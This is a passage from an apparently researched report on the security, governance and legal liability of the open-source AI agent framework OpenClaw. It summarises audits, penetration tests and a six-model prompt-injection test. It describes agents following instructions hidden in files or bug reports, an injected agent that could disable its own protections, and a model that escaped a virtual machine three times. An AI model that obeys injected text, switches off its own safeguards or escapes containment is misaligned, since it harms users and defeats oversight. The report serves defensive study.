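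The total is not unusual for the programme. Trail of Bits lists 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases, about 29 per codebase, though not all are vulnerabilities. OpenClaw did better than most projects at fixing issues, since maintainers across the programme had accepted patches for only 23% of all reported issues.

An audit can't rule out other flaws. One maintainer whose project had paid for an audit the year before said that Patch the Planet found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Another described bugs that several audits and a large AI search had missed. Trail of Bits chose these comments to promote its work, but they also suggest that later reviewers may find flaws its own audits missed.

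Comparing the findings of two teams that work separately could give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 24 flaws, the other finds 20, and six are on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 80, and both teams missed 42 of them. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first.

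### IBM's penetration tests and design review

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at IBM Research attacked two closed products in 2025, then examined OpenClaw's design and code as they stood in February 2026. The team did not run a penetration test on OpenClaw, so the paper has no success rate for attacks on it.

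One closed product was an assistant that diagnosed bugs in software projects, and the other let customers build their own agents. The team ran its own commands on the computers hosting both and found that the containers there were poorly isolated. On the second product, files could survive from one session to the next, so one customer might have seen another's data.

The bug assistant acted only on bug reports that a person had approved, and its developers treated that approval as consent to everything the agent then did. But a report could contain instructions that the agent could read and that were hidden from the person approving it. The company's monitoring didn't help much either, because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service and looked normal. Two products are a small sample, but they are evidence against assuming that a company's stricter internal review makes its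 agents safe.

Eykholt and colleagues credited OpenClaw with many layers of defence and identified two weaknesses in them. First, owners can set rules for the whole gateway, one agent, one session or one tool, and it is hard to work out which rule takes precedence. Second, an owner can easily write a valid rule that doesn't do what they intended, and an automatic check of the settings won't detect the mistake because it has no information about what the owner intended.

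The other weakness is that an agent outside the sandbox can edit its own code and settings, so a prompt injection could in theory get it to switch off its protections one by one. Eykholt and colleagues think this weakness follows from letting an agent act as its user, and that no single patch can remove it.

They also found that OpenClaw had withdrawn its repository for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design. The project had listed formal verification among its defences for sessions, tools and several other parts. Without the repository, outsiders can't tell what the proofs covered, so they shouldn't count formal verification as a defence.

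### A behavioural test with six models

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw with six models and gave it 47 risky or malicious tasks with each. Some tasks hid instructions in a file, some disguised a harmful command, and others asked for administrator rights. The agent had up to three turns per task, and the team simulated the most dangerous actions.

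The team tested OpenClaw unmodified, then added its own approval layer. The layer checked each tool call against a list of safe commands and a set of warning signs, and held risky calls until a person approved them.

| Model | Tasks blocked, out of 47 | With the added layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 (83%) | 43 (91%) |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 (68%) | 34 (72%) |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 23 (49%) | 31 (66%) |
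| Kimi K2.5 | 13 (28%) | 15 (32%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 (23%) | 12 (26%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 (17%) | 9 (19%) |

The choice of model affected the results far more than the added layer did. In one task, the agent had to summarise a file that contained an instruction to send private data to a stranger. Claude and Qwen did not follow the instruction with or without the layer, while Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed it in both cases. A success rate for OpenClaw therefore means little unless the tester names the model.

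The average defence rate over all 47 tasks was about 45%. The paper's summary gives an average of 17%, which is easy to mistake for the overall result but covers only three tasks, which tested whether the agent would stay inside its work folder. With six models tested, that 17% represents about three successes in 18 results.

Those three tasks used an ordinary folder as the "sandbox", so they didn't test OpenClaw's container sandbox either. In the first round of tests, the team recorded attempts to leave the folder but didn't stop them. The 17% therefore shows that models often read files outside a folder when asked to, not that they can break out of a container. Shan and colleagues recommend using a container.

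The figures for the added layer are probably optimistic. Shan and colleagues calculated them by adding the layer's new blocks to the model's earlier refusals, which assumes the model would refuse the same tasks again. They also left tests with human operators to future work. People approve most dangerous requests, as Anthropic found with Claude Code, so a layer that depends on their approval may stop much less in practice.

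Testers can compare models by giving them the same fixed list of tasks, which the improvised attacks in *Agents of Chaos* did not allow. But developers can train a model on a published list, so testers need new tasks from time to time.

### The figure of 512 vulnerabilities

People often repeat that a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. The number appears to come from an automated scan that someone posted on the project's GitHub page in late January 2026, when the program was still called Clawdbot. If so, it counts everything the scanner flagged, before anyone had checked which findings were real.

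A scanner may flag the same mistake many times, or flag a password in a test file that protects nothing. A maintainer can still work through the list and may find serious flaws in it. But the 512 findings are things to check, whereas the 24 in the Trail of Bits review are flaws that people had confirmed, so comparing the two numbers can't show that OpenClaw became 95% safer.

The figure is close to the 535 advisories that OpenClaw had published by the end of April, but that may not make it more believable, because the maintainers had accepted the reports behind those advisories.

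### Checking fixes that AI has written

An audit helps users only if the fixes work, and AI increasingly writes those fixes. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,480 attempts by ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six recently disclosed flaws in programs such as Linux and Chrome. 1Password chose flaws that needed complicated repairs.

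The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix. Of the rest, 26.0% removed the flaw without causing other problems. Another 20.1% removed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, introduced a new one, or did both. Correct guidance raised the share of clean fixes only to 31%, and wrong guidance cut it to 15%.

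The exact percentages are doubtful because the models under test also graded the patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had each model grade its own work and the other's, then averaged the two grades. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, points out that these grades agreed with human review only 65.9% of the time. In the Linux case, the graders noticed a known error in 24 of the 248 patches that contained it. The study also had no comparison group of human programmers, and the Linux maintainers' own first fix contained the same error.

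Trail of Bits responded that the benchmark "misrepresents AI patching". The company has a stake in the dispute, since it uses AI to write patches and the 1Password paper criticises two patches from Patch the Planet. But there is other evidence that AI can do better under different conditions. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, the best agents correctly fixed about 71% of 63 crashes in open-source programs, with up to three attempts at each crash and automatic tests after every attempt.

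An attempted fix cost 1Password between $2 and $3, so a project can generate more fixes than its maintainers can check. Models often close the route shown in the report but leave another route to the same flaw open. A good audit contract therefore covers a second check of the released fix, preferably by someone who didn't write it. That person should look for other routes to the flaw and confirm that ordinary tasks still work. OpenClaw's statement that it fixed the audit's findings would be stronger if it included the results of such a check.

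### Independence from OpenAI

OpenAI runs the audit programme with Trail of Bits and supplies the models. It also donates to the OpenClaw Foundation and employs Steinberger, so it has an interest in OpenClaw looking safe. Projects in the programme get free access to OpenAI's products, which gives maintainers a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Nothing suggests that Trail of Bits softened its findings. The firm depends on its reputation with many other customers, and it has publicly advised against using ClawHub in sensitive settings. The ties are more likely to affect what the auditors examine. For example, OpenClaw now runs OpenAI's models through Codex, OpenAI's agent software, by default, and an audit sponsored by OpenAI is not the best way to find out whether that arrangement creates risks for users.

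An audit can also miss the same flaws as a project's own checks if both rely on the same company's models. OpenClaw already checks new code with several scanners, including OpenAI's Codex Security, and the auditors also used Codex. The human engineers reduce this risk, but a follow-up review with another company's models would reduce it further.

The programme also leaves disclosure to the maintainers. This protects users while a fix is being prepared, but it lets the maintainers decide what the public learns about their own project. The foundation has several donors, so it could pay for the next audit from a common fund and let the auditors choose part of the scope. It could also agree in advance that the auditors will publish their own report once the fixes are out.

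### When to audit and what to publish

Few hobbyists can pay for an audit before publishing a weekend project, and an audit of OpenClaw in November 2025 would have been out of date within weeks. A quick automated test is more realistic. Ethiack's automated tester found the one-click flaw in under two hours, so a similar test before OpenClaw became popular might have spared users that flaw.

The developer can also write a threat model before the first release. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that AI models rate every finding as critical without guidance, and that a project's own security documentation greatly reduces false alarms. A page or two written early would save work in every later audit.

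The first version that can run commands for someone who messages it from another device would be a better trigger for a full audit than a set number of users, because the developer knows when that version is coming. A full audit makes more sense once many people depend on the program, but it can take weeks to arrange, and a program can become popular sooner than that. OpenClaw became popular within days, almost eight months before the Trail of Bits results came out.

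Auditing every release would be impossible. Judging by GitHub's August total, OpenClaw had gained about 365 commits a day since mid-February, so the maintainers would add around 2,500 during a one-week audit. Auditing the parts that change who can do what, such as the shared sessions in version 2.0, is more practical. That version already contained fixes from the Trail of Bits review, so the auditors must have found the flaws they fixed before it came out. Reviewing the finished version would be a sensible next step. Behavioural tests are easier to automate, and the project could repeat them whenever it recommends a new model.

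A useful public report states which version and parts were examined, how long the audit took, who paid for it, and what the auditors had to leave out. It also lists each flaw with the version that fixes it, and any flaws that remain unfixed. OpenClaw published its account of its audit 22 days after version 2.0, which gave owners some time to update first. Projects should commit to publishing an audit before they know its results, because otherwise the public will mostly see the favorable ones.

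## Who answers for the project, in practice and in law

In OpenClaw's first months, Steinberger was the only person who could decide which fixes to release after an audit, and the only one who might have had to pay if an agent did harm. By late 2026 he shared the work with a foundation, a group of volunteers and several large companies, and European law treats each of them differently.

### From one developer to a group of volunteers

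Steinberger started OpenClaw alone and paid for it himself. Fortune reported in February 2026 that he was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had approached him personally, but Steinberger chose OpenAI, where he expected to get the "latest toys" for building agents.

Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that a foundation would house OpenClaw as an open-source project and that OpenAI would continue to support it. Steinberger wrote that it had always been important to him that OpenClaw stay open source. The foundation didn't launch until July, so for about five months Steinberger, the project's main decision-maker, worked for OpenAI while the foundation was still being set up.

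Volunteers did much of the work in that period. The Information's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* describes them trying to keep up with demand while it was still undecided whether the project would remain a hacker experiment or become a tool companies could rely on.

In a GitHub interview filmed about six months into the project, several maintainers explained how they had joined. Vincent Koc turned to security work because he couldn't get Steinberger's attention. Brad Groux, who knew Microsoft's products, thought of a plugin for Microsoft Teams. Val Alexander began by answering users' questions in voice chat. They became maintainers by doing useful work, and none of them described an election or a contract.

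Contributors had badges showing how many of their changes the project had accepted, and maintainers treated the badges as a sign that a contributor could be trusted. This system was easy to game, and according to Koc, some people copied other contributors' proposals to build credibility. Steinberger now values a record of the contributor's conversation with an AI agent, because it shows whether the person thought about the change.

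Maintainers also often finish or rewrite a proposal themselves. This is kind to beginners, but it means a contributor, the contributor's agent and a maintainer may each have written part of the same change. In practice, the person who accepts the change has to answer for it.

### The OpenClaw Foundation

OpenClaw announced in July 2026 that the foundation was a 501(c)(3), the usual American legal form for a charity. Nobody owns such an organisation or can take its profits. Anyone may ask to see its annual tax return, which lists its income, directors and the pay of its best-paid staff. If the foundation's financial year is the calendar year, its 2026 return is due in May 2027.

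The foundation began with ten full-time staff. Six are engineers, including Koc as chief architect, and four handle partnerships, finance, community and recruitment. The foundation named the University of Michigan, OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company as major donors. It called the university its largest donor but did not disclose the amounts.

| | Early 2026 | After the foundation's launch |
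|---|---|---|
| Who makes the technical decisions | Steinberger | Steinberger |
| Who signs off releases | Steinberger | Steinberger and a foundation employee |
| Who works for the project full time | no paid staff | ten foundation staff |
| Who covers the costs | mainly Steinberger | donors, including OpenAI |

Some companies also pay people to work on OpenClaw. Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, employs the maintainer Sally O'Malley, and Tencent supplies full-time maintainers. Most of the other maintainers have day jobs elsewhere.

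Steinberger described the new release process on OpenClaw's blog in spring 2026. He used to publish releases alone but now shares the job with "another OpenClaw Foundation employee", and each release must pass scripted checks before sign-off. His wording leaves it unclear whether he counted himself as a foundation employee while working at OpenAI.

It is also unclear whether both people must approve a release. If either can publish alone, releases can continue when one of them is away, but an attacker who takes over one account could publish a malicious version. Requiring both to approve would force the attacker to take over two accounts. This would have been inconvenient when OpenClaw was releasing a version every two days, but the inconvenience seems minor given that the program can run any command on its users' computers.

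The announcement names no board of directors, gives no procedure for replacing Steinberger, and doesn't identify who controls the OpenClaw name or the official npm package. The name and package may matter more than the code, which anyone can copy. Automatic updates come from the official package, so whoever controls it decides what is installed on the computers of users who receive them.

### How neutral the foundation is

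Red Hat argues that when a single company backs a popular project, people worry that the company will switch to a more restrictive licence or start charging for features that used to be free. A neutral foundation, it says, makes this less likely. In *State of the Claw* (2026), a conference talk, Steinberger similarly says that independent governance and maintainers from several companies should keep OpenClaw from depending on any one organisation.

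Outsiders had doubted that personal agents could stay independent. In *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, Battelle (2026) repeats a 2024 prediction that agents for booking travel or negotiating insurance bills won't work if they are "beholden to the same business models currently driving Big Tech". A charity has no shareholders to push it towards such a model, but its donors and partners might, because they have products to sell.

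The foundation is fairly neutral about which models people can use. OpenClaw works with models from OpenAI's competitors. More than 30 organisations work with the foundation, many of them competitors.

Control of the project is much less neutral. According to the announcement, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". Steinberger also runs a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs, which works on what he calls "shared product improvements". OpenAI therefore pays the person who decides how OpenClaw treats OpenAI's competitors. It also supplies free use of its models and a security tool. Together with Steinberger's salary, these contributions could be worth more than the university's donation, though nobody has published the figures.

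Steinberger can have a conflict of interest even if he acts in good faith. In spring, he pointed out that people who run GPT models through OpenAI's Codex software get its checks on individual actions. These checks make OpenClaw safer, and they also give people a reason to choose OpenAI's models. If Steinberger has to decide whether to prioritize building equally good checks for other companies' models, his employer, OpenAI, has an interest in what he decides.

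OpenAI has committed to keeping the project open and independent. That promise would be easier to believe if the foundation had a board where no AI company's employees held a majority, and if Steinberger took no part in decisions such as which model to recommend. Publishing the value of each donation, including free services and staff time, would also help.

The role of the foundation's supporters is also unclear. Red Hat first described itself as a founding member, but a version of its post dated 9 September, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026), describes the company as a sponsor. The distinction could affect who has power, because in some foundations members vote and sponsors only contribute. The change may also be only a correction.

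### What an unpaid maintainer owes users

OpenClaw's MIT licence provides the software "as is", with no warranty that it works or suits a particular purpose. It also says the authors are not liable for claims or damages arising from the software. Under these terms, if an agent deletes a folder of family photos, the user bears the loss.

Many programmers think this is how it should be. Rich Hickey, creator of the programming language Clojure, argued in a 2018 essay that using open-source software entitles people to nothing beyond what the licence grants. Users get a working program and the right to change it from an author who received no payment and made no promise. If publishing a weekend project created a duty to maintain it, fewer people would publish, and careful people would probably be the first to stop.

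The opposing view is that wide adoption changes the relationship between maintainers and users. OpenClaw's users can't realistically check the code, and most depend on the official project for fixes. The maintainers also learn about flaws before anyone else can act on them. An author who knows that hundreds of thousands of people may be running a program with access to their email can foresee harm in a way that the author of an obscure script cannot.

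It makes more sense to base duties on what people control and what they promise than on popularity alone. Steinberger didn't choose for OpenClaw to become famous in January 2026, and a volunteer who fixes a Telegram bug one evening hasn't taken on responsibility for every gateway.

On that basis, a volunteer maintainer owes users honesty about known dangers, reasonable care with the account that publishes releases, and a clear notice if the project stops receiving fixes. None of these requires answering every report by a deadline. The foundation owes more because it has paid staff, invites people who have never written code to install the program, and says everyone can trust OpenClaw to be there for the long term. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026), a machine-written notice of The New Stack's November interview with Koc, indicates that the foundation is now also seeking large companies as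 customers, which makes it hard for the foundation to claim the leniency people give hobby projects.

Good safety decisions can be unpopular, though. The maintainers told GitHub that tightening the limits on the agent's workspace drew complaints from users. An unpaid maintainer who accepts a duty to protect users may therefore have to spend free time arguing with them about safety limits.

The disclaimer also has legal limits. It can bind people who accept the licence, but OpenClaw can harm people who never installed it, as when an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post. Some countries also restrict disclaimers. Under German law, someone who gives a thing away is generally liable only for harm caused intentionally or through gross negligence. This protects an ordinary volunteer, but not one who knowingly releases something dangerous and hides the danger.

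### When a company builds on the code

Under the MIT licence, a company that sells a product containing OpenClaw only has to keep the copyright notice and the licence text. It doesn't have to publish its changes, pay anyone or report the flaws it finds. Steinberger told GitHub that companies don't contribute back by default, and described many as just maintaining their own copy "and not caring".

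The company owes its customers whatever its contract and consumer law require. It can't pass a customer's claim on to a volunteer who disclaimed all liability, so it takes on the risk of code it didn't write. That is fair, since the company earns the money and chooses the customers. Red Hat plans to make OpenClaw part of its products for running agents in large organisations, and reliability is a large part of what it sells.

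If a company fixes a flaw only in its own version, an attacker may be able to study the fix and use the flaw against everyone running the free version. European law will soon require companies to share more information about such flaws and fixes.

### Manufacturers, contributors and stewards

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. It applies to a program only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, and the European Commission confirms that the same condition applies to open-source software. An author's duties depend on which of three groups they belong to.

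A manufacturer develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. The definition includes products that are free of charge, so giving a program away doesn't automatically put its maker outside the act. The question is whether the maker earns money from it in some other way. The act's recitals, which explain how to read its rules, list several signs of commercial activity:

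- charging for technical support beyond what it costs to provide
- using the program as a platform for selling other services
- requiring personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability
- accepting donations that exceed the cost of developing and providing the program

Accepting donations doesn't make a project commercial if the author doesn't intend to make a profit. For example, a project that costs its author $10,000 a month and receives $8,000 in donations is clearly non-commercial. If it received $12,000, the author's intentions would start to matter. Publishing regular releases or accepting help from companies also doesn't make a project commercial by itself.

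The act doesn't apply to contributors, meaning those who supply code to an open-source product that is someone else's responsibility. A person who sends OpenClaw a fix therefore takes on no legal duties under the act, even if companies later sell software that includes it.

An open-source software steward is an organisation that provides long-term support for particular open-source programs intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. Only a legal person, such as a foundation or company, can be a steward, so a volunteer acting alone cannot. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers and may not put the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, on the software.

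Prighter's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* reproduces a steward's main duty, which is to write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting by the developers. Stewards must also cooperate with the authorities, but the act exempts them from its fines.

EU law addresses the dispute about popularity by placing duties on an organisation that supports a widely used program, but not on individual volunteers.

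Under the act, placing a program on an open repository or package manager doesn't by itself count as supplying it commercially, so GitHub and npm aren't responsible for OpenClaw merely because people download it there. The same rule probably covers other people's skills on ClawHub, unless ClawHub starts to earn money from them.

### Reporting duties since 11 September 2026

Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. Manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products already on the market.

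noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the deadlines. Suppose a company sells an agent built on OpenClaw and learns at noon on a Monday that a thief has used a flaw in it to steal a customer's keys. The company owes an early warning by noon on Tuesday and a fuller notification by noon on Thursday. It then owes a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

Few of OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories would have triggered this reporting deadline, because the European Union counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. For example, the one-click flaw of January 2026 would not have required a report in early February even if the duty had already applied, because nobody had confirmed an attack.

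The rule also works less well for software that runs on people's own machines, because a company can report only what it knows about, and the maker of a locally installed agent may never learn that someone used a flaw against a customer. Collecting no usage data protects customers' privacy but also leaves the company with less to report.

It is less clear when stewards must start reporting. The 11 September date applies to Article 14, which covers manufacturers. Article 24 extends some of the reporting duties to stewards that take part in development, but it is not among the provisions that start early. Read literally, these provisions require stewards to report only from December 2027. A foundation that learned of real attacks before then would still have good reason to tell the authorities.

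The main duties, which start in 2027, will change much more. Manufacturers will have to assess risks, design products securely and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists this period as generally at least five years. OpenClaw supports each monthly version for at least a month, so a company selling it will have to do much of the long-term maintenance itself or pay someone else to.

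The company will also have to check the open-source parts it uses, for example by looking at their history of security updates. If it finds a flaw in one of them, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. These duties would address part of Steinberger's complaint about companies that keep their own copies. They may also give OpenClaw's maintainers more reports to read.

On 27 July 2026 the Commission published guidance on how to apply the act. The guidance is not binding, but national authorities are expected to consult it. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) reports that it changed no obligations or dates. The EU's legal database marks the act as changed, but the current consolidated text carries the original publication date of 20 November 2024, which suggests a correction rather than a later amendment.

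### The Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities act against an unsafe product, while the Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation from its manufacturer. Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product can be defective because its manufacturer failed to provide security updates.

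The new directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024 to replace one from 1985, expressly treats software as a product. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones.

As adopted, the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a commercial product, the directive allows an injured person to claim against the company for a defect in the software, but not against the volunteer who wrote it.

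Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation only for death, injury, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes. If a commercial agent wiped a family's photos, the family might have a claim, but a freelancer whose invoices it deleted would probably have to rely on the contract or on national law. A leak of private email doesn't destroy the data, so a victim would need to use data protection law.

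A court would also have to decide whether vulnerability to prompt injection is a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A company could argue that no agent is immune, but it would struggle to use the defence for undiscoverable defects, because prompt injection is well known. The company's choices about sandboxing and approval would probably matter a great deal, since it could have limited the damage even without eliminating the vulnerability.

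A company can't use contract terms to exclude this liability towards an injured person. The MIT disclaimer therefore would not protect a company that sells the code to consumers in the EU, although it does protect a volunteer who gives the same code away.

### Three kinds of release

The table applies both laws to a hobbyist who publishes an agent framework for free, to the OpenClaw Foundation, and to a company that sells a modified version. No court has yet ruled on cases like these, so the entries are interpretations of the legal text.

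| | Hobbyist | OpenClaw Foundation | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role under the Cyber Resilience Act | outside the act | probably a steward | manufacturer |
| Reporting duty since 11 September 2026 | none | probably none until December 2027 | yes |
| Fines under the act | none | none as a steward | possible |
| Claims under the new Product Liability Directive | excluded | probably excluded | possible, including for defects in OpenClaw's code |

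The hobbyist's position is safe as long as the project doesn't become a business. Selling a subscription for faster help or using the agent to direct people to a paid service could make it one. A hobbyist who wants to earn money from a framework should get legal advice before the first sale, even if the code stays free.

The foundation fits the description of a steward well. It hosts and directs OpenClaw's development, and Microsoft builds on the code and regularly contributes to it, which the act treats as a sign of intended commercial use. As a non-profit, the foundation can raise money without becoming a manufacturer, provided all surplus after costs goes to its non-profit aims. Its status would need reassessing if it started selling its own edition of OpenClaw.

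Whether the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the company's product depends largely on how the company delivers it. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Commission's guidance distinguishes installed software, which the act covers, from software that people only access remotely. A company that runs the gateway on its own servers for customers who use an ordinary web page may fall outside the act. If it also supplies a phone app that can't work without those servers, the act covers the servers' software as part of the product. Moving the agent to the cloud doesn't remove the risk of liability under the Product Liability Directive, which applies to software however the company delivers it.

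OpenAI does not become OpenClaw's manufacturer just by employing Steinberger and donating to the foundation. If it sells in the EU an agent that contains OpenClaw's code, it becomes the manufacturer of that agent.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. Responsibility depends mainly on contracts and state law about negligence and defective products. American courts usually enforce a clear "as is" disclaimer between the parties, at least for financial losses, so the MIT licence gives OpenClaw's developers more protection there than it gives a commercial seller in Europe.

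Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, which suggests that judges may treat at least some AI services like other consumer goods. Because that case concerned a company with its own app and customers, it offers little guidance on the liability of a volunteer who publishes code.

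Volunteers may also benefit from the US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, which protects unpaid workers for non-profits from claims of ordinary negligence. It doesn't cover gross negligence or deliberate harm, or protect the organisation itself. OpenClaw's unpaid maintainers therefore have a better defence now that the project is a charity, as long as they act within the role the foundation gives them. Maintainers whose employers pay them for the work might not qualify.

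The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, offers voluntary guidance. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure agents, and in February it started an initiative on agent standards. Ignoring NIST's guidance breaks no law, but companies often copy it into their contracts, and a lawyer in a negligence case could use it to show what a careful developer would have done.

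## What employers, governments and model providers can still control

Nobody can recall a framework's code once people have copied it, but an agent still needs a computer to run on, accounts to use and a model to call. Employers own many of those computers and accounts, and governments can set rules for their own offices and for regulated businesses. Model providers can refuse requests from a framework or charge more for them.

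### Company bans

Some employers banned OpenClaw as soon as they heard of it. Jason Grad, who runs a technology startup, told his 20 employees to keep the program, then called Clawdbot, off company hardware and "away from work-linked accounts". Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes his message from a Wired report. It also includes a Meta executive's account of warning his team that anyone who ran OpenClaw on a normal work computer could be fired. Despite the headline, this was one executive's instruction to his team, not a ban across Meta.

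The South Korean companies Naver (search), Kakao (messaging) and Danggeun (online marketplace) had banned OpenClaw by early February, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports. CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* is broader, covering OpenClaw, Moltbook and "any related/associated tools" on every device and server the company manages. This wording also covers renamed copies and perhaps rivals such as NanoClaw, but employees have to guess which other tools count as related.

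A ban is easiest to enforce on computers the employer manages. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) gives security staff seven searches for agents and suspicious add-ons. Four look for the name OpenClaw or one of two earlier names, so they would miss a modified and renamed copy. Another lists outside apps with extensive access to company accounts, which could reveal an agent whatever its name.

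An employee can get around a ban on running OpenClaw on company hardware by installing it on a private laptop and connecting a work mailbox. The agent can then read the same email. Grad's rule was better than a hardware ban because it also covered accounts. An employer can enforce such a rule by requiring an administrator's approval before an outside program connects to a work account, and by allowing logins only from managed devices. Neither measure stops someone from sending documents to a private address, and both inconvenience staff who have good reasons to work from their own computers.

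As McKerchar of Sophos warned, staff tend to ignore a ban on agents if they are given no alternative. Someone secretly using an agent is also unlikely to report that it leaked a file, so the employer may learn of the leak much later than it would have under a more permissive policy.

### Separate machines and limited accounts

An employer can instead allow an agent and limit what it can reach. In February 2026 Microsoft advised treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials", meaning a program that shouldn't be trusted but has lasting access to some of the user's accounts. Microsoft considered it unsuitable for an ordinary work or home computer and thought most organisations might do best not to use it. For those that wanted to try it, Microsoft recommended a separate machine, accounts created only for the agent, data that isn't sensitive, and constant monitoring.

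Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gave similar advice in May in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), which draws on the experience of the country's technology and cybersecurity agencies and of companies including Microsoft and Tencent. IMDA also advises organisations to run several agents with narrow jobs instead of one that can do everything.

| Measure | What it protects | What it costs |
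|---|---|---|
| A separate machine | files and passwords on the everyday computer | the agent can't use the programs and files there |
| Accounts only for the agent | the owner's own accounts, if a thief takes the agent's keys | someone has to share each folder or message the agent needs |
| Several agents with narrow jobs | everything outside the job of a hijacked agent | more agents to maintain, and they can't easily combine what they know |
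| Approval for irreversible actions | deleted data, payments, messages to outsiders | work stops until a person answers |

The business owner with a folder of scanned invoices could take the first two measures quite easily. The owner could copy the folder to an old laptop, let the agent rename the files and copy them back. But the agent couldn't then email the customers who hadn't paid, because it would have no access to the owner's mailbox. The invoices are also sensitive, so an owner who followed Microsoft's advice strictly wouldn't give them to the agent at all.

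IMDA warns that a container or virtual machine may not isolate an agent well enough by itself, because containers share the core of the operating system with the computer they run on. Most virtual machines don't share it, but they can fail too. The OpenAI model that Trail of Bits tested escaped from one three times. A separate physical computer is safer, although an agent running on it can still attack other devices on the same network.

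The more useful part of the Singapore guidance is IMDA's advice to run safety controls on a system the agent can't change, because an agent that can switch off its own emergency stop or delete its own logs isn't contained. IMDA also recommends sending all the agent's outgoing traffic through a separate checkpoint that blocks unapproved addresses and can add the real passwords to requests, so that the agent never holds them. Approval rules belong outside the agent as well, because a model can stop following an instruction in its prompt, as happened when Summer Yue lost email.

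IMDA also advises testing the limits by asking the agent to do things it shouldn't be able to do. Anyone can easily run this test, and it would catch a sandbox that someone had configured but never turned on. OpenClaw stored its logs in a temporary folder that the computer emptied at every restart, which was also easy to overlook. An owner who noticed something odd and restarted the machine could have destroyed the evidence.

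Microsoft expects some attacks to succeed anyway, so it advises reinstalling the agent regularly, and immediately after any strange behaviour. An owner can back up the agent's workspace without its passwords and restore it on a clean machine. But if a prompt injection has planted a false note in the agent's memory, restoring a recent backup could bring it back. It is safer to keep several older backups and read the agent's saved instructions before restoring one.

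All of this takes staff time. IMDA sensibly asks for stronger safeguards in companies than in personal experiments, but a freelancer may keep client files and run a personal experiment on the same laptop.

### Microsoft's change of position

Microsoft's own use of OpenClaw changed quickly. In early March 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an investors' conference that he couldn't launch OpenClaw because people would see it as "Microsoft launching a virus". According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (2026), he also called OpenClaw "a fantastic innovation".

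Some of his employees were already building on it. Omar Shahine, a long-time Microsoft manager, had made a personal assistant with OpenClaw in his spare time and demonstrated it to colleagues on 26 February. By the end of March, Shahine had a new job bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft 365, the company's office software. GeekWire reports that by 1 May more than 3,000 employees a day were testing a desktop program called ClawPilot, up from 100 a week earlier. In June, Microsoft announced Scout, an always-on agent "powered by OpenClaw open-source technology", and offered it to selected customers as an experiment.

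In September Microsoft changed Scout's name to Autopilot. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new OS for work’*, says it runs in the cloud, has its own identity and memory, and keeps working while its user is away. It was still not widely available in mid-November, when Quickenden (2026), in *Copilot Autopilot is coming…*, expected it "very soon". Quickenden also noted that customers would pay for it by usage, on top of the $30 Copilot licence. TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026) said it was for "frontier-level clients".

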